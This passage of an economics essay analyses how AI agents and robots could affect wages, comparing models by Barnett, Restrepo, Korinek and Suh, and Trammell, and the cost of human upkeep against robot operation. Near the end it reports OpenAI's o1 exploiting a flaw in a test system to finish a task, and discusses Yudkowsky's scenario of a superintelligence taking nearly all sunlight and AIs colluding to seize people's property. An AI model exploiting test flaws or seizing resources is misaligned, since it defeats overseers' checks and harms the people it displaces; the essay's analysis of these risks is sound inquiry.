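Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 public listings on February 20. About a third came through software connections, which both people and AI agents can use. The median offer was $25 per worker, and the median listing had 29 applicants. The site marked only 37 listings as completed, and for 35 of those it recorded no filled positions. Requesters can close a listing themselves, so a "completed" mark doesn't prove that anyone did the work or got paid.

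A larger count from May 31 gives a better idea of who was hiring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one from RentAHuman.

| | Number of listings | Share of all 779 |
|---|---|---|
| Posted by a person, according to the label | 676 | 87% |
| Posted by an AI agent or bot, according to the label | 72 | 9% |
| Needed physical action | 378 | 49% |
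| Already cancelled | 404 | 52% |

Of the listings labeled as coming from AI agents, 54, or three-quarters, asked for physical action. They came from at most 20 requester names, and nobody has checked the labels. The searches may have missed some listings, but 54 is very few for a website that claimed half a million users within weeks of launch. Two smaller sites had one open or past listing between them.

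In October, most listings on RentAHuman still came from people who run or use agents rather than from the agents themselves, its founder, Alexander Liteplo, told the newspaper El País. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two completed jobs. A Hungarian artist curious about the site paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign about being hired by an AI. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The Budapest job paid $35 an hour, about what light cleaning costs in the United States, but both buyers may have been paying for the novelty.

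The company's revenue is also weak evidence of demand from AI. *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, includes Liteplo's claim of $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Workers could buy a verified badge for $9.99 a month, so about 2,000 badges would bring in that much even if no AI agent hired anyone.

AI agents could still make small jobs easier to buy. Suppose someone who earns $30 an hour offers $25 for a photograph of a shop front and receives 29 applications. Reading each one for a minute would take $14.50 worth of time, which may make the job not worth posting. An AI could read them all for a few cents. Checking the work would still be a problem, though. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the listings required a photograph as proof and 31% required proof of identity, which takes up workers' time and reduces their privacy.

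If agents did start hiring people on a large scale, the jobs probably wouldn't pay much. By late 2026 RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, and Liteplo says the site concentrates on tasks anyone can do. Cheap AI thinking raises the pay of heat-pump installers only while few people can do that work, but almost anyone can hold a sign, so a buyer with 29 applicants has no reason to raise the price.

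### Paying people to train robots

Some purchases of human labor make later purchases less likely. A customer who pays a person to fold laundry has to pay again next week, but a robot company that pays someone to film the chore or guide a robot through it keeps the recording and can use it to train every robot it sells.

Physical Intelligence trained its model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. At $30 an hour, 20,000 hours of this work would cost $600,000, about the same as employing ten people full-time for a year. Robots and supervision would cost extra, but the expense is modest for a company hoping to sell thousands of robots.

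The people who provide the data have little power to demand payment for the jobs it might eliminate. Suppose 100 workers each record 200 hours and earn $6,000, and their recordings let robots replace 1,000 people a year earlier than otherwise. If those 1,000 people earned $60,000 a year and can't find other work, they lose $60 million in wages, a hundred times what the company paid for the data. A worker who refuses to take part gives up $6,000, and the company hires someone else. Only an agreement among most of the people able to make the recordings would change the outcome, and it would be hard to keep when websites recruit in a hundred countries.

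RentAHuman already advertises data collection and product testing as well as errands, though not specifically for robots. How long robot companies will keep buying demonstrations depends on how much their robots learn from each one. Physical Intelligence's newer model and the robots that learn from one another's attempts both need less human teaching for each task. If Brooks is right that video doesn't capture touch, videos of people doing chores will be worth less than companies hope, and the people in them will keep their jobs for longer.

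Teleoperated robots could affect local workers sooner than autonomous ones, because a person still controls them. Suppose a robot costs $4 an hour to own and run, and works at half a person's speed under remote control. It then takes two hours to do what a person does in one. With an operator who earns $30 an hour, that work costs $68. With an operator in another country who earns $5 an hour, it costs $18, which is less than the $30 a local cleaner charges. The buyer is still paying for human skill, but the local cleaner has to compete with people thousands of kilometers away. The robot can also record every movement the operator makes, so the company collects training data while a customer pays for the work.

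## What happens to wages when AI workers can be copied

The earlier examples compared one worker with one robot and assumed that pay elsewhere stayed the same. That assumption fails once AI can do most jobs, because people who lose work in one trade face the same competition in the next. But an economy with far more workers, counting AI, also produces more, and some of the extra output can go into tools that make people more productive. Economists disagree about which effect on wages would be larger.

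### Ten times as many workers

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses AGI to mean technology that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. He starts from a standard formula for how a country's output depends on its labor and its capital, meaning machines, buildings and infrastructure:

Output = productivity × labor^a × capital^b

In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output. The formula for the wage is therefore:

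Wage = a × productivity × labor^(a − 1) × capital^b

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls when labor grows and nothing else does. AI that can replace people counts as labor here, so adding a billion AI copies lowers the wage as much as adding a billion people without any tools.

Barnett gives no values for the exponents. The table uses 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for capital, which roughly matches how income now divides between workers and owners. In the rows with fixed land, the exponent is 0.1 for land, and the exponents for labor and capital add up to 0.9.

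| Change | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| 10 times the labor, same capital | 40% |
| 10 times the labor and capital | 100% |
| 10 times the labor and capital, fixed land | 79% |
| 10 times the labor and capital, fixed land, 26% higher productivity | 100% |

Wages fall most when labor grows faster than capital, and Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI arrives. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take enormous planning and slow permitting. But he expects AI to speed up construction, so his argument doesn't depend on capital staying fixed.

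Land is harder to add than labor or capital. When labor and capital grow together on the same land, productivity has to rise about 7% with each doubling to keep wages level. If robots and factories doubled every year, as Binder thinks possible, productivity would have to rise about 7% a year. Without any rise in productivity, a millionfold expansion would cut wages to a quarter of their starting level.

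### Copies arrive before robots

Barnett's formula has one term for all labor, so it can't show what happens if AI copies take over office work long before robots can work on building sites. The next table splits the term in two, with an exponent of 0.4 for office work and 0.2 for manual work. A third of the workforce then does manual work, as in Binder's industrial economy, and everyone earns the same at the start. Each row adds a change to those in the rows above it, and the calculations leave out land.

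| Change | Office wage compared with the start | Manual wage compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies raise office labor to 10 times its old level | 25% | 251% |
| All human office workers take up manual work | 31% | 104% |
| Robots raise manual labor to 10 times its old level | 40% | 40% |
| Capital grows to 10 times its old level | 100% | 100% |

Manual workers do best in the period after AI copies arrive but before robots do. Even without robots, they lose nearly all of that gain if office workers retrain for manual jobs. Once robots are common, manual workers are no better off than office workers, and the wages of both depend on how quickly the economy adds buildings, vehicles and tools.

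The fall to 40% is probably less likely for manual work than for office work, because by the time there are enough robots to do nine-tenths of manual work, the economy will also have had to build a lot of other capital.

### Innovation and its limits

AI copies could also do research, which would raise productivity. Barnett thinks this could keep wages steady or rising for many years after companies widely adopt AGI, as innovation has done since the Industrial Revolution. But he doesn't expect this to last, because productivity has physical limits. If it grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

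As discoveries run out, wages would again depend on land and energy. Before the Industrial Revolution, technology improved so slowly that population growth used up the gains, and most people earned barely enough to live. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers and pushed pay back up. AI copies don't need food, and their owners would keep adding them as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Wages could then fall as low as that cost, which could be well below what a person needs to live.

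The 30,000-year calculation shows that growth has to slow at some point, but gives almost no indication of when. Barnett thinks technology is still far from its limits. Faster research would protect wages for a while, but it would also make technology reach those limits sooner. Productivity takes about 700 years to rise a thousandfold at 1% a year, but only about 26 years at 30% a year. His guess of a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence by 2045 is therefore a judgment about the speed of change, which the formula can't determine.

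### A wage set by the cost of a replacement

Restrepo's model ties wages to the compute needed to replicate a person's work, plus energy if the work is physical. It divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to grow without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or arts and crafts, can stay at its present level without holding back growth.

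In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. Suppose only people repaired power lines. As the rest of the economy grew, each repair would become more valuable, until it made sense to automate the job even if that took a huge amount of compute. People could still repair lines after that, but they would earn only the value of the compute and energy their work saved.

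Suppose replicating an hour of line repair takes 20 units of compute and energy, and each unit could earn $2 doing something else. No employer would pay a person more than $40 an hour for that work. The table shows how this cap changes when replication takes a quarter as many units.

| Situation | Units to replicate an hour | What a unit earns elsewhere | Highest wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | $2 | $40 |
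| Only line repair gets cheaper | 5 | $2 | $10 |
| All work gets cheaper | 5 | $8 | $40 |

If machines become four times as productive at every job, using one for line repair means giving up four times as much work elsewhere. The repairer's pay therefore falls only if machines improve faster at line repair than at other jobs. This makes a breakthrough in robot hands a greater threat to manual workers' pay than AI that gets better at everything.

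For physical jobs, the wage cap is close to the cost of robot work in the earlier break-even formula, with compute and energy priced at their value in other uses. Restrepo leaves out coordination costs, which would lower the cap.

People in supplementary work earn less than the cap. Suppose automating a hotel porter's job would cost $40 an hour, but so many people are willing to do the work that the wage is $25. The hotel has no reason to automate, but it would buy machines if porters' pay rose above $40. Restrepo concludes that supplementary work could offer stable jobs, but not pay that keeps rising with the economy.

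Labor's share of income shrinks toward zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. Restrepo puts a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations per second, and all the world's computers, based on a 2023 estimate, at 10^21. Computing capacity would have to double 16 to 23 more times to match eight billion brains. At a doubling every two years, that would take 33 to 46 years, and labor could then earn at most half of all income. After another hundredfold increase, it could earn at most about 1%. These figures are only a rough guide because replicating a person's work could take far more or far less computing than a brain does, and physical work also needs robots.

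### Why Barnett and Restrepo reach different wages

In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income disappears, but the average wage ends up at least as high as before AGI. He proves this by imagining a representative group of workers sent to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly what they used to. If employers outside paid them less than that, moving them into the zone would raise the economy's output. In a competitive market, any such gain would already have been made, so average pay outside must be at least as high as the old wage.

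The proof requires that workers can keep working as before without buying anything that has become scarce. Suppose a farmer grows $70,000 of food a year, pays $10,000 to rent land and keeps $60,000. If companies that want the land for data centers and solar panels bid the rent up to $40,000, the farmer keeps only $30,000, so going back to the old way of working no longer guarantees the old income.

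Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the economy depends on other finite resources. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land income together would still rise. A farmer who owned the land would have at least the $70,000 they had before, so whether people lose out would depend partly on who owns the land.

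Barnett expects land, energy or some other fixed resource to matter more in the long run. With the exponent of 0.1 for land, if replicating every kind of work took a quarter as much compute, the earnings of a unit of compute would rise from $2 to about $7, rather than to $8. The cap on the line repairer's wage would then fall from $40 to about $35. One such improvement does little harm, but many in a row would eventually bring the wage below what a person needs to live. Restrepo avoids that outcome by leaving out fixed resources and assuming that the compute needed to replicate each kind of work settles at a level above zero.

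Even if Restrepo is right about the average wage, many people could still earn less, as the line repairer did when only that job became cheaper to replicate.

### How much automation it takes to lower wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. In its model, making any product requires many different tasks, and machines can do a growing fraction of them. Labor is scarce as long as each task that needs people has fewer workers than each automated task has machines.

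Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 people and enough machines to do the work of 1,000 people. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those tasks gets the equivalent of 12.5 workers, while each of the other 20 gets only five people. The shortage of people on those 20 tasks limits output, so human work pays well. If machines can do 95 tasks, each of those gets the equivalent of about 10.5 workers, and there are 20 people available for each of the remaining five, which is more than those tasks need. Some people therefore go back to tasks that machines also do, and everyone's wage falls to the price of having a machine do the same work.

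The threshold depends only on how much machine capacity there is per person:

Automation threshold = machines ÷ (machines + people)

Labor stops being scarce when machines can do 91% of tasks if there are ten machine workers per person, or 99% of tasks if there are 99 per person. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with ten machine workers per person, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then soon fall by about 85%. A long period of rising pay for manual workers would therefore not be good evidence that their wages were safe.

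Investment can postpone the fall in wages by adding machines, which raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh simulate the race between investment and automation in several scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
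| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Machines take over 1% a year, but a resource such as minerals is fixed | They peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25 |

The years count from the start of each simulation and aren't forecasts. Korinek and Suh chose the 5- and 20-year periods to match the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI.

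Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, if some tasks always remain for people. With the parameters used in the simulations, automating 5% of the remaining human tasks each year makes wages grow by 10% a year in the long run. Automating 9% a year makes wages grow by 18%, the fastest possible rate. At 15% automation, wages grow by only 6%, and if automation exceeds 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages stop growing.

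The burst of automation resembles a world in which AI takes over office work and leaves physical jobs to people. In the model, though, displaced office workers can move into the remaining tasks at once, which greatly increases the supply of labor for those tasks. If retraining takes years, as in the heat-pump town, skilled manual workers' pay could rise during the period when it collapses in the model.

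How quickly a trade's pay falls depends on what is holding automation back. In Restrepo's model, pay falls gradually if the software exists but compute is scarce, and suddenly if compute is plentiful and the software arrives late. Suppose a repair technician earns $80 an hour because no robot can do the job. If a software update lets thousands of existing robots do it for $15, the technician's pay drops to $15 almost at once. If the same update arrives when there are only a few capable robots, customers bid up the price of renting them, and the technician's pay falls slowly as factories build more. Since robots take time to build, gradual declines seem more likely for manual workers than for office workers.

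Counting automated tasks may also be an unreliable way to predict when wages will fall. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell describes a colleague who had to explain an idea to him by email and then discuss it in a video call. An AI could have written the email, but she would have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. The same could be true of a mechanic who inspects a pump and then repairs it. A robot that can only inspect the pump might save no time, while one that can do both could take the whole job. Wages might then hold up longer than expected from the number of automated tasks, and fall faster afterward.

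### Whether copies have to lower wages

AI that still needs people at some stage can reasonably be counted as capital, not labor, in Barnett's formula. Ten times the capital with the same labor would raise the wage to 2.5 times its old level. Machines have mostly worked this way since the Industrial Revolution. Power looms replaced hand weavers but still needed people to run them, and more people bought cloth as it got cheaper. This reasoning doesn't apply to Barnett's case, in which AI also runs the looms and takes any new jobs that appear.

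Trammell doubts that wages must fall, even under full automation. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that the effect on wages depends on how closely machines can replace people and on what happens to output when labor and capital both grow.

| If labor and capital both double | Wages if machines replace people imperfectly | Wages if machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
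| Output less than doubles | Unclear | Fall |
| Output doubles | Rise | Unclear |
| Output more than doubles | Rise | Rise |

Imperfect replacement means that machines could make everything alone but get more done with some human help. Trammell gives this example:

Output = (√machines + √people)²

With one unit of people and one of machines, the wage is 2 and labor receives half of all income. With 100 units of machines, the wage rises to 11, although labor's share falls to 9%. People earn more than five times as much because each person works with far more machinery.

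If robots can perfectly replace people, and doubling both labor and capital doubles output, adding robots is like adding people who bring their own equipment. The wage then depends on the cost of a robot relative to other equipment. With a capital exponent of 0.4, making robots ten times cheaper while other prices stay the same would lower the wage to 40% of its original level. If all equipment became cheaper at the same rate, the wage wouldn't change. Todd estimates that robot costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. Ten doublings would therefore cut robot costs by about 90%, lowering the wage to about 41% of its original level if no other equipment got cheaper.

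Trammell thinks scarce land has only a weak effect on wages at present, because only a small share of income goes to natural resources. Halving land's exponent to 0.05 would leave the wage at 89% of its starting level after a tenfold expansion, instead of 79%. But he limits this claim to economies not too different from today's. After hundreds of doublings of AI and robots, land could take a much larger share of income.

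He also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. Suppose a fully automated factory returns 40% a year, while a new crane for a human building crew returns 8%. Investors will put their money into the factory, leaving the crew with fewer and older tools. In Trammell's formula with a capital exponent of 0.4, a tenfold rise in the productivity of automated production cuts the wage to about 22% of its previous level. To prevent that, the technology that makes human workers more productive would have to improve about 4.6-fold. Manual workers would be especially exposed because much of their output depends on vehicles, lifts and power tools.

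Barnett replied under the post that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Barnett considers them fairly plausible in the long run, while Trammell's post mostly leaves their likelihood open. Trammell disagrees more directly with Korinek and Suh, who calculated where wages would settle if machines could replace people perfectly. He calls that calculation misguided because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of which parameter to hold fixed. Their threshold can still help show when labor stops being scarce, but it can't be used to predict how much workers would earn afterward.

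### Customers who want a person

The models so far mostly assume that buyers care about the product, not who made it. But Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, argued in a June 2026 discussion with Trammell, hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that people will pay extra for some services because a person provides them. A horse pulling a cart has no such advantage, because the passenger only cares about reaching the destination.

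Imas and his colleagues tested this by asking people how much they would pay for an art print. People would pay much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they were willing to pay much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas attributes this to the connection that buyers of the unique print felt with the artist. He says nobody has yet collected the data needed to show how many jobs have this kind of value.

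Trammell expects spending on such work to become a tiny share of the economy. He compares it to spending on singers, which is still a negligible share because people invented thousands of other things to buy. A Mongolian of the distant past, he suggests, might have predicted that rich people would tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers.

Pay could still rise. If income grows 50-fold while the share spent on human services falls from 20% to 2%, people still spend five times as much on them. Workers benefit only if the money reaches many of them. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on his model, Restrepo argues that even a priceless art form would raise pay for only a select few. He also thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of human touch in most services, for example with an AI therapist who is always available and knows the patient perfectly.

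Some physical work could keep this advantage, especially nursing and serving food, where the customer meets the worker. The advantage offers less protection to people who lay cables or repair pumps, because few customers see them. Trammell also agreed with Patel that people could slow down a production line designed for AI, much as they did in the automated mine.

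## What it costs to keep a person alive compared with running a machine

Whether people can live on a falling wage depends on what they need to stay alive. A robot's owner can switch it off after work, but a person has to eat, drink and stay warm on days off too, so the wage for each hour of work has to cover several hours of living expenses.

### Energy and land for one person

An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours of energy, an average of 116 watts. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization assumes 2,330 kilocalories a day for a healthy diet, according to Dairynews.today's *FAO*. Someone who works 40 hours a week has to eat for all 168, or 4.2 hours for every hour worked, so each hour of work takes about 0.49 kilowatt-hours of food.

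Growing, transporting and cooking the food also takes fuel and electricity. Suppose this comes to five units for each unit of energy in the food, or 580 watts. Heating and lighting a small room might average another 300 watts. Even desalinating 50 liters of seawater a day, at 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, would add only about 8 watts. The total of nearly 890 watts is a rough illustration, since people in warm countries may need no heating.

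Food also takes land. Suppose a hectare produces 3.5 tonnes of wheat a year, with 3,400 kilocalories in each kilogram. That wheat could feed nearly 14 people who ate nothing else, so each would need about 740 square meters, almost the area of three tennis courts. A diet with meat would usually need much more land.

### How much energy a humanoid uses

Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, measured 135 watts for a G1 standing still, including its onboard computers. Moving its left arm changed its power draw by −5 to +27 watts. The draw can fall because some positions put less load on the motors than the starting position. Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii (2026), in *Stay Seated*, measured 111 watts for a G1 standing and 101 watts for one sitting on a chair, but ran only one 60-second trial of each.

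Walking takes somewhat more power. The robot in *X2-N* (2026), which can switch between feet and wheels, used 128 to 173 watts when walking and 94 to 111 when rolling. The G1's 421 watt-hour battery usually lasts two hours, so the robot draws about 210 watts on average. Larger robots can need far more at peak. *ToddlerBot* (2025) mentions that laboratory power supplies for full-scale humanoids often exceed 2,000 watts, but that is the supplies' maximum output, not the robots' average use.

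A more capable AI might also need chips in a data center. The last row of the table assumes 700 watts for them, including cooling.

| Worker | Power | Energy per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| Person, food alone | 116 watts at all hours | 0.49 kWh |
| Person, fuel and electricity for food, shelter and water | About 890 watts at all hours | 3.7 kWh |
| Robot at a person's speed | 210 watts while working | 0.21 kWh |
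| Robot at half a person's speed | 210 watts while working | 0.42 kWh |
| Robot at half speed, with data-center chips | 910 watts while working | 1.8 kWh |

A robot that matched a person's speed would use less than half the energy in the person's food. At half speed it would use nearly as much energy as the food contains, and with the data-center chips it would use almost four times as much. Even then, it would need only about half the fuel and electricity used for the person's whole upkeep. The table leaves out the energy used to build a robot or raise a child.

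People have the clearest energy advantage over humanoid robots in work that uses the whole body. *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) compares the modeled mechanical power of people and a humanoid making the same movements. People were much more efficient at jumping, squatting and walking in place, partly because their tendons are elastic, but had little advantage when clapping or raising their arms. Using a person instead of a humanoid therefore saves more energy in a job with a lot of walking than in one at a workbench.

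Better software can reduce that advantage. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated G1 with gravity tilted slightly, as if it were walking downhill, and then gradually removed the tilt. When they combined this with data on human walking, a real G1 needed 16.3% less energy to walk forward a given distance. Without the human data, it needed 4.5% less, which was within the normal variation between trials.

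The comparison also changes if the person will be alive and fed whether or not anyone hires them. An hour of physical work might make them eat an extra 200 kilocalories, or 0.23 kilowatt-hours. That is about what the robot uses in an hour at full speed, before counting any electricity its AI uses in a data center.

### The cheapest human life in dollars

Electricity is such a small part of a robot's cost that energy use alone is a poor guide to whether a robot or a person is cheaper to hire. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the extreme poverty line at $3.00 a day, in dollars adjusted for local prices, which is a very low estimate of the cost of a person's upkeep. The Bank based this figure on the median of 23 low-income countries' official poverty lines, which was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04. Those national lines mostly reflect the cost of food and other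 basic needs.

The poverty line of $3 a day may not cover a healthy diet. The cheapest healthy diet cost an average of $4.28 a day worldwide in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?*, and about 2.7 billion people couldn't afford it. Part of the gap comes from inflation, since the poverty line uses 2021 prices. The table shows what a worker who supports nobody else must earn from a 40-hour week to meet each standard. The last row is an assumed budget for living very cheaply in a rich country.

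| Standard | Cost per day | Cost per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty line | $3.00 | $0.53 |
| Healthy diet, world average, food only | $4.28 | $0.75 |
| Poverty line typical of upper-middle-income countries | $8.30 | $1.45 |
| $15,000 a year in a rich country | $41 | $7.19 |

In the favorable case worked out earlier, a robot cost $2.64 for the work a person does in an hour. That is about five times what a person must earn per hour to live at the extreme poverty line. The gap is actually wider, because food and rent are cheaper in poor countries but robots aren't. If local prices are a third of American ones, upkeep worth $3.00 at American prices costs a foreign buyer $1.00.

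The robot already costs less than a worker who needs $7.19 an hour. Todd's lowest long-run figure for the robot, 20 cents an hour, is less than half of what the poorest worker needs. Coordination costs can cancel a person's advantage much sooner, since $3 an hour in coordination alone is more than the robot costs in the favorable case.

Food is a more expensive source of energy than electricity. A healthy diet is cheapest in North America, where it costs $3.02 a day, or about $1.11 per kilowatt-hour of food energy. That is 11 times the electricity price Todd used for robots.

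### Why hunger would no longer hold wages up

Barnett pointed out that hunger once set a lower limit on wages. Suppose a valley has work for 1,000 people at $3 a day, just enough to live on. If 200 more people arrive, pay falls to $2.50. Pay returns to $3 only after some people starve or leave and others have fewer children, bringing the number of workers back to 1,000.

If machines can do the valley's work for $1 a day, the limit on how far pay can fall disappears, because their owners will add more machines until a day's work pays $1. When people leave, the owners replace them with machines, and pay stays at $1. Pay can rise again only if machines become more expensive or the work becomes more valuable.

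Pay could fall below the full cost of a machine for a while. Of the $2.64 machine cost in the favorable case, 76 cents goes toward the purchase price. If companies build too many robots, owners who have already paid for theirs will still rent them out for anything above the remaining $1.88. Manufacturers would stop making new ones at that price, but the old ones might keep wages down for years.

Barnett expects machines to need less energy than people for the same work, even if their hardware is no more efficient than a human body. People get tired, forget things and lose concentration, so part of the energy that keeps them alive produces nothing an employer can use. The measurements above partly support him for physical work, but only if robots become about as fast as people and don't need much extra computing.

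### How machines could make food more expensive

Machines also compete with people for the land and energy needed to produce food. Barnett thinks a large enough population of AI workers could push up the price of land until a person's wages no longer bought enough food.

If solar panels produce an average of 5 watts per square meter of land, counting nights and the gaps between rows, the 740 square meters that grow one person's wheat could supply 3,700 watts of electricity. That would be about 32 times the energy in the wheat, and enough to run 17 G1s around the clock.

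Farmers have to match what a landowner could earn from solar panels. If panels earned $2,000 per hectare a year after equipment costs, that would add about 40 cents a day to the cost of feeding each person. At $20,000 a year, it would add about $4 a day, which is more than the extreme poverty line of $3. Rich customers would barely notice, but someone living on $3 a day could no longer buy enough wheat.

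Prices wouldn't have to rise that far if food could be made without fields. A factory that turned electricity into food at 20% efficiency would need 580 watts per person, which solar panels could supply from 116 square meters. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $1.39 a day. People would need less land but would still have to bid against the owners of robots and data centers for power.

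The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage will keep people in work. He accepts that the argument can fail if people and AI need the same scarce resources. AI raises the price of food when data centers compete with farms for land or power, but not when it only uses more chips, which can't grow food.

### When the same worker is worth hiring

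A person whose labor is worth less than their upkeep may still find work, depending on who owns the resources they live on. Suppose a worker's upkeep is $20 a day, and a day of their work is worth $12 to a buyer after coordination costs. If they already have enough money to live on, they would work a day for $5.

| Who owns what | Who pays the $20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The worker gets $25 a day from investments | The worker, with or without a job | Any wage between $5 and $12 benefits both sides |
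| The worker has only wages | The worker, out of their wages | The job pays at most $12, which isn't enough to live on |
| One actor controls all land, food and energy | That actor | Keeping the worker loses $8 a day |

A worker who lives on investments is worth hiring because the employer doesn't pay for their upkeep. If the employer had to support the same worker, it would give up whatever else the food, housing and land could have produced, and the worker would be no more productive.

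People who live only on wages also have to compete with people who have other income. If enough pensioners and shareholders will work for $6 a day, the job pays closer to $6 than $12.

How long labor stays worth buying also depends on who owns what. Suppose a day of work is worth $28 now and loses $4 of value each year as robots get cheaper. After two years, people who have only wages could no longer cover their upkeep, and a single owner of everything would start losing money on them. Someone who also has investment income could still find work for almost six years.

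An actor that controlled everything might keep people longer if it had few other uses for the resources. If a worker produced $12 a day, and the $20 of food and housing they needed could produce only $8 worth of anything else, keeping the worker would gain $4 a day. This is most likely before there are enough machines to use the land and energy, because those resources become more valuable elsewhere as robots multiply. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argued that if AI needs fewer physical resources than a person to do the same work, it makes sense to use the person's share to produce more AI labor.

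Ricardo's argument applies only to people who can refuse to trade and instead live on what they own. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this point in response to Yudkowsky. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the dictator would still want each country to specialize in what it did relatively well. But the Portuguese would no longer be guaranteed to gain from it because, like horses, they couldn't choose to be left alone.

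The essay adds that even if Europeans could get richer by trading with Native Americans, they might have got richer still by taking the land. Suppose an actor makes $4 a day by trading with a person whose land and food would be worth $20 a day to it. Seizing them would bring in an extra $16 a day. If the seizure cost $20,000 in fighting and damage, it would pay off after 1,250 days, or about three and a half years. A stronger actor would face lower costs, so profitable trade doesn't protect people from having their land and food seized.

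### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of resources elsewhere. He imagines one that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of its energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

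People might offer to work in exchange for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares that to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault would buy it only if he valued it at more than $77 and couldn't get one for less. Similarly, the superintelligence would accept the offer only if people could produce more with the sunlight than it could. This is the case in which one actor controls everything, applied to all of humanity.

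His argument assumes that the superintelligence wants nearly all the energy it can get and doesn't care about people. He expects it to want that much energy because companies are trying to build AI that keeps working on hard problems. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a computer program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system, started the program and got the answer. This is good evidence that training can make an AI persist at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy.

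One reply is that keeping people alive would take very little of the available energy. Yudkowsky himself calculates that human bodies need 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in all. That leaves out the energy lost in growing food. If sunlight averages 150 watts per square meter, the light that falls on one person's wheat carries nearly 1,000 times the energy in the grain. Feeding eight billion people would still take only about 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even a weak preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for an AI to do so. Yudkowsky agrees, but he doesn't expect current training methods to produce an AI with that preference.

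### Whether ownership would protect people

Another reply is that people might keep their property and so not depend on others for sunlight. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written by three people at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, predicts that wages will collapse while most people become much richer. Governments and investors would receive the income that machines produce. The paper calculates that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult more than $150,000 a year.

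This future has been compared to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but only citizens can receive most welfare benefits. The example shows that a small group can live well on other people's work while it controls the government, and that people outside the group may receive little. Whether humans would be in the citizens' position depends on whether they kept control of the machines.

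High returns could make small savings enough to live on, but they could also raise rents. At a 5% return, someone needs $300,000 in investments to cover upkeep of $15,000 a year. At 40%, which Trammell supposed an automated factory might earn, they need only $37,500. But a landlord who could earn 40% elsewhere would have to charge about $80,000 a year for a $200,000 apartment to match that return, unless robots made housing much cheaper to build. People who already own their homes would therefore be much safer than people who rent.

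Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital could starve, but consider this unlikely in rich democracies. Their reason is that governments there have spent a growing share of income on welfare over the past century. But those governments needed workers and taxpayers, and the trend might not continue when they no longer do. Barnett's earlier essay adds that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

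AI systems that owned property might respect people's property because the same laws protected their own. That reason would disappear if they could protect one another's property without protecting people's. As long as machines need human workers to maintain them, seizing people's property would also risk losing those workers.

People in poor countries cost far less to support, so they could live on their wages for longer as robots became cheaper, but they have less in savings and welfare to fall back on after that. If robots cost $2.64 an hour and coordination costs were $1, employers could pay people up to $1.64. That is three times what someone at the extreme poverty line needs, but less than a quarter of the $7.19 needed in the rich country. About 838 million people lived below that poverty line in 2022. Few of them are likely to own shares in AI companies, and their governments may be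 unable to tax companies based abroad.

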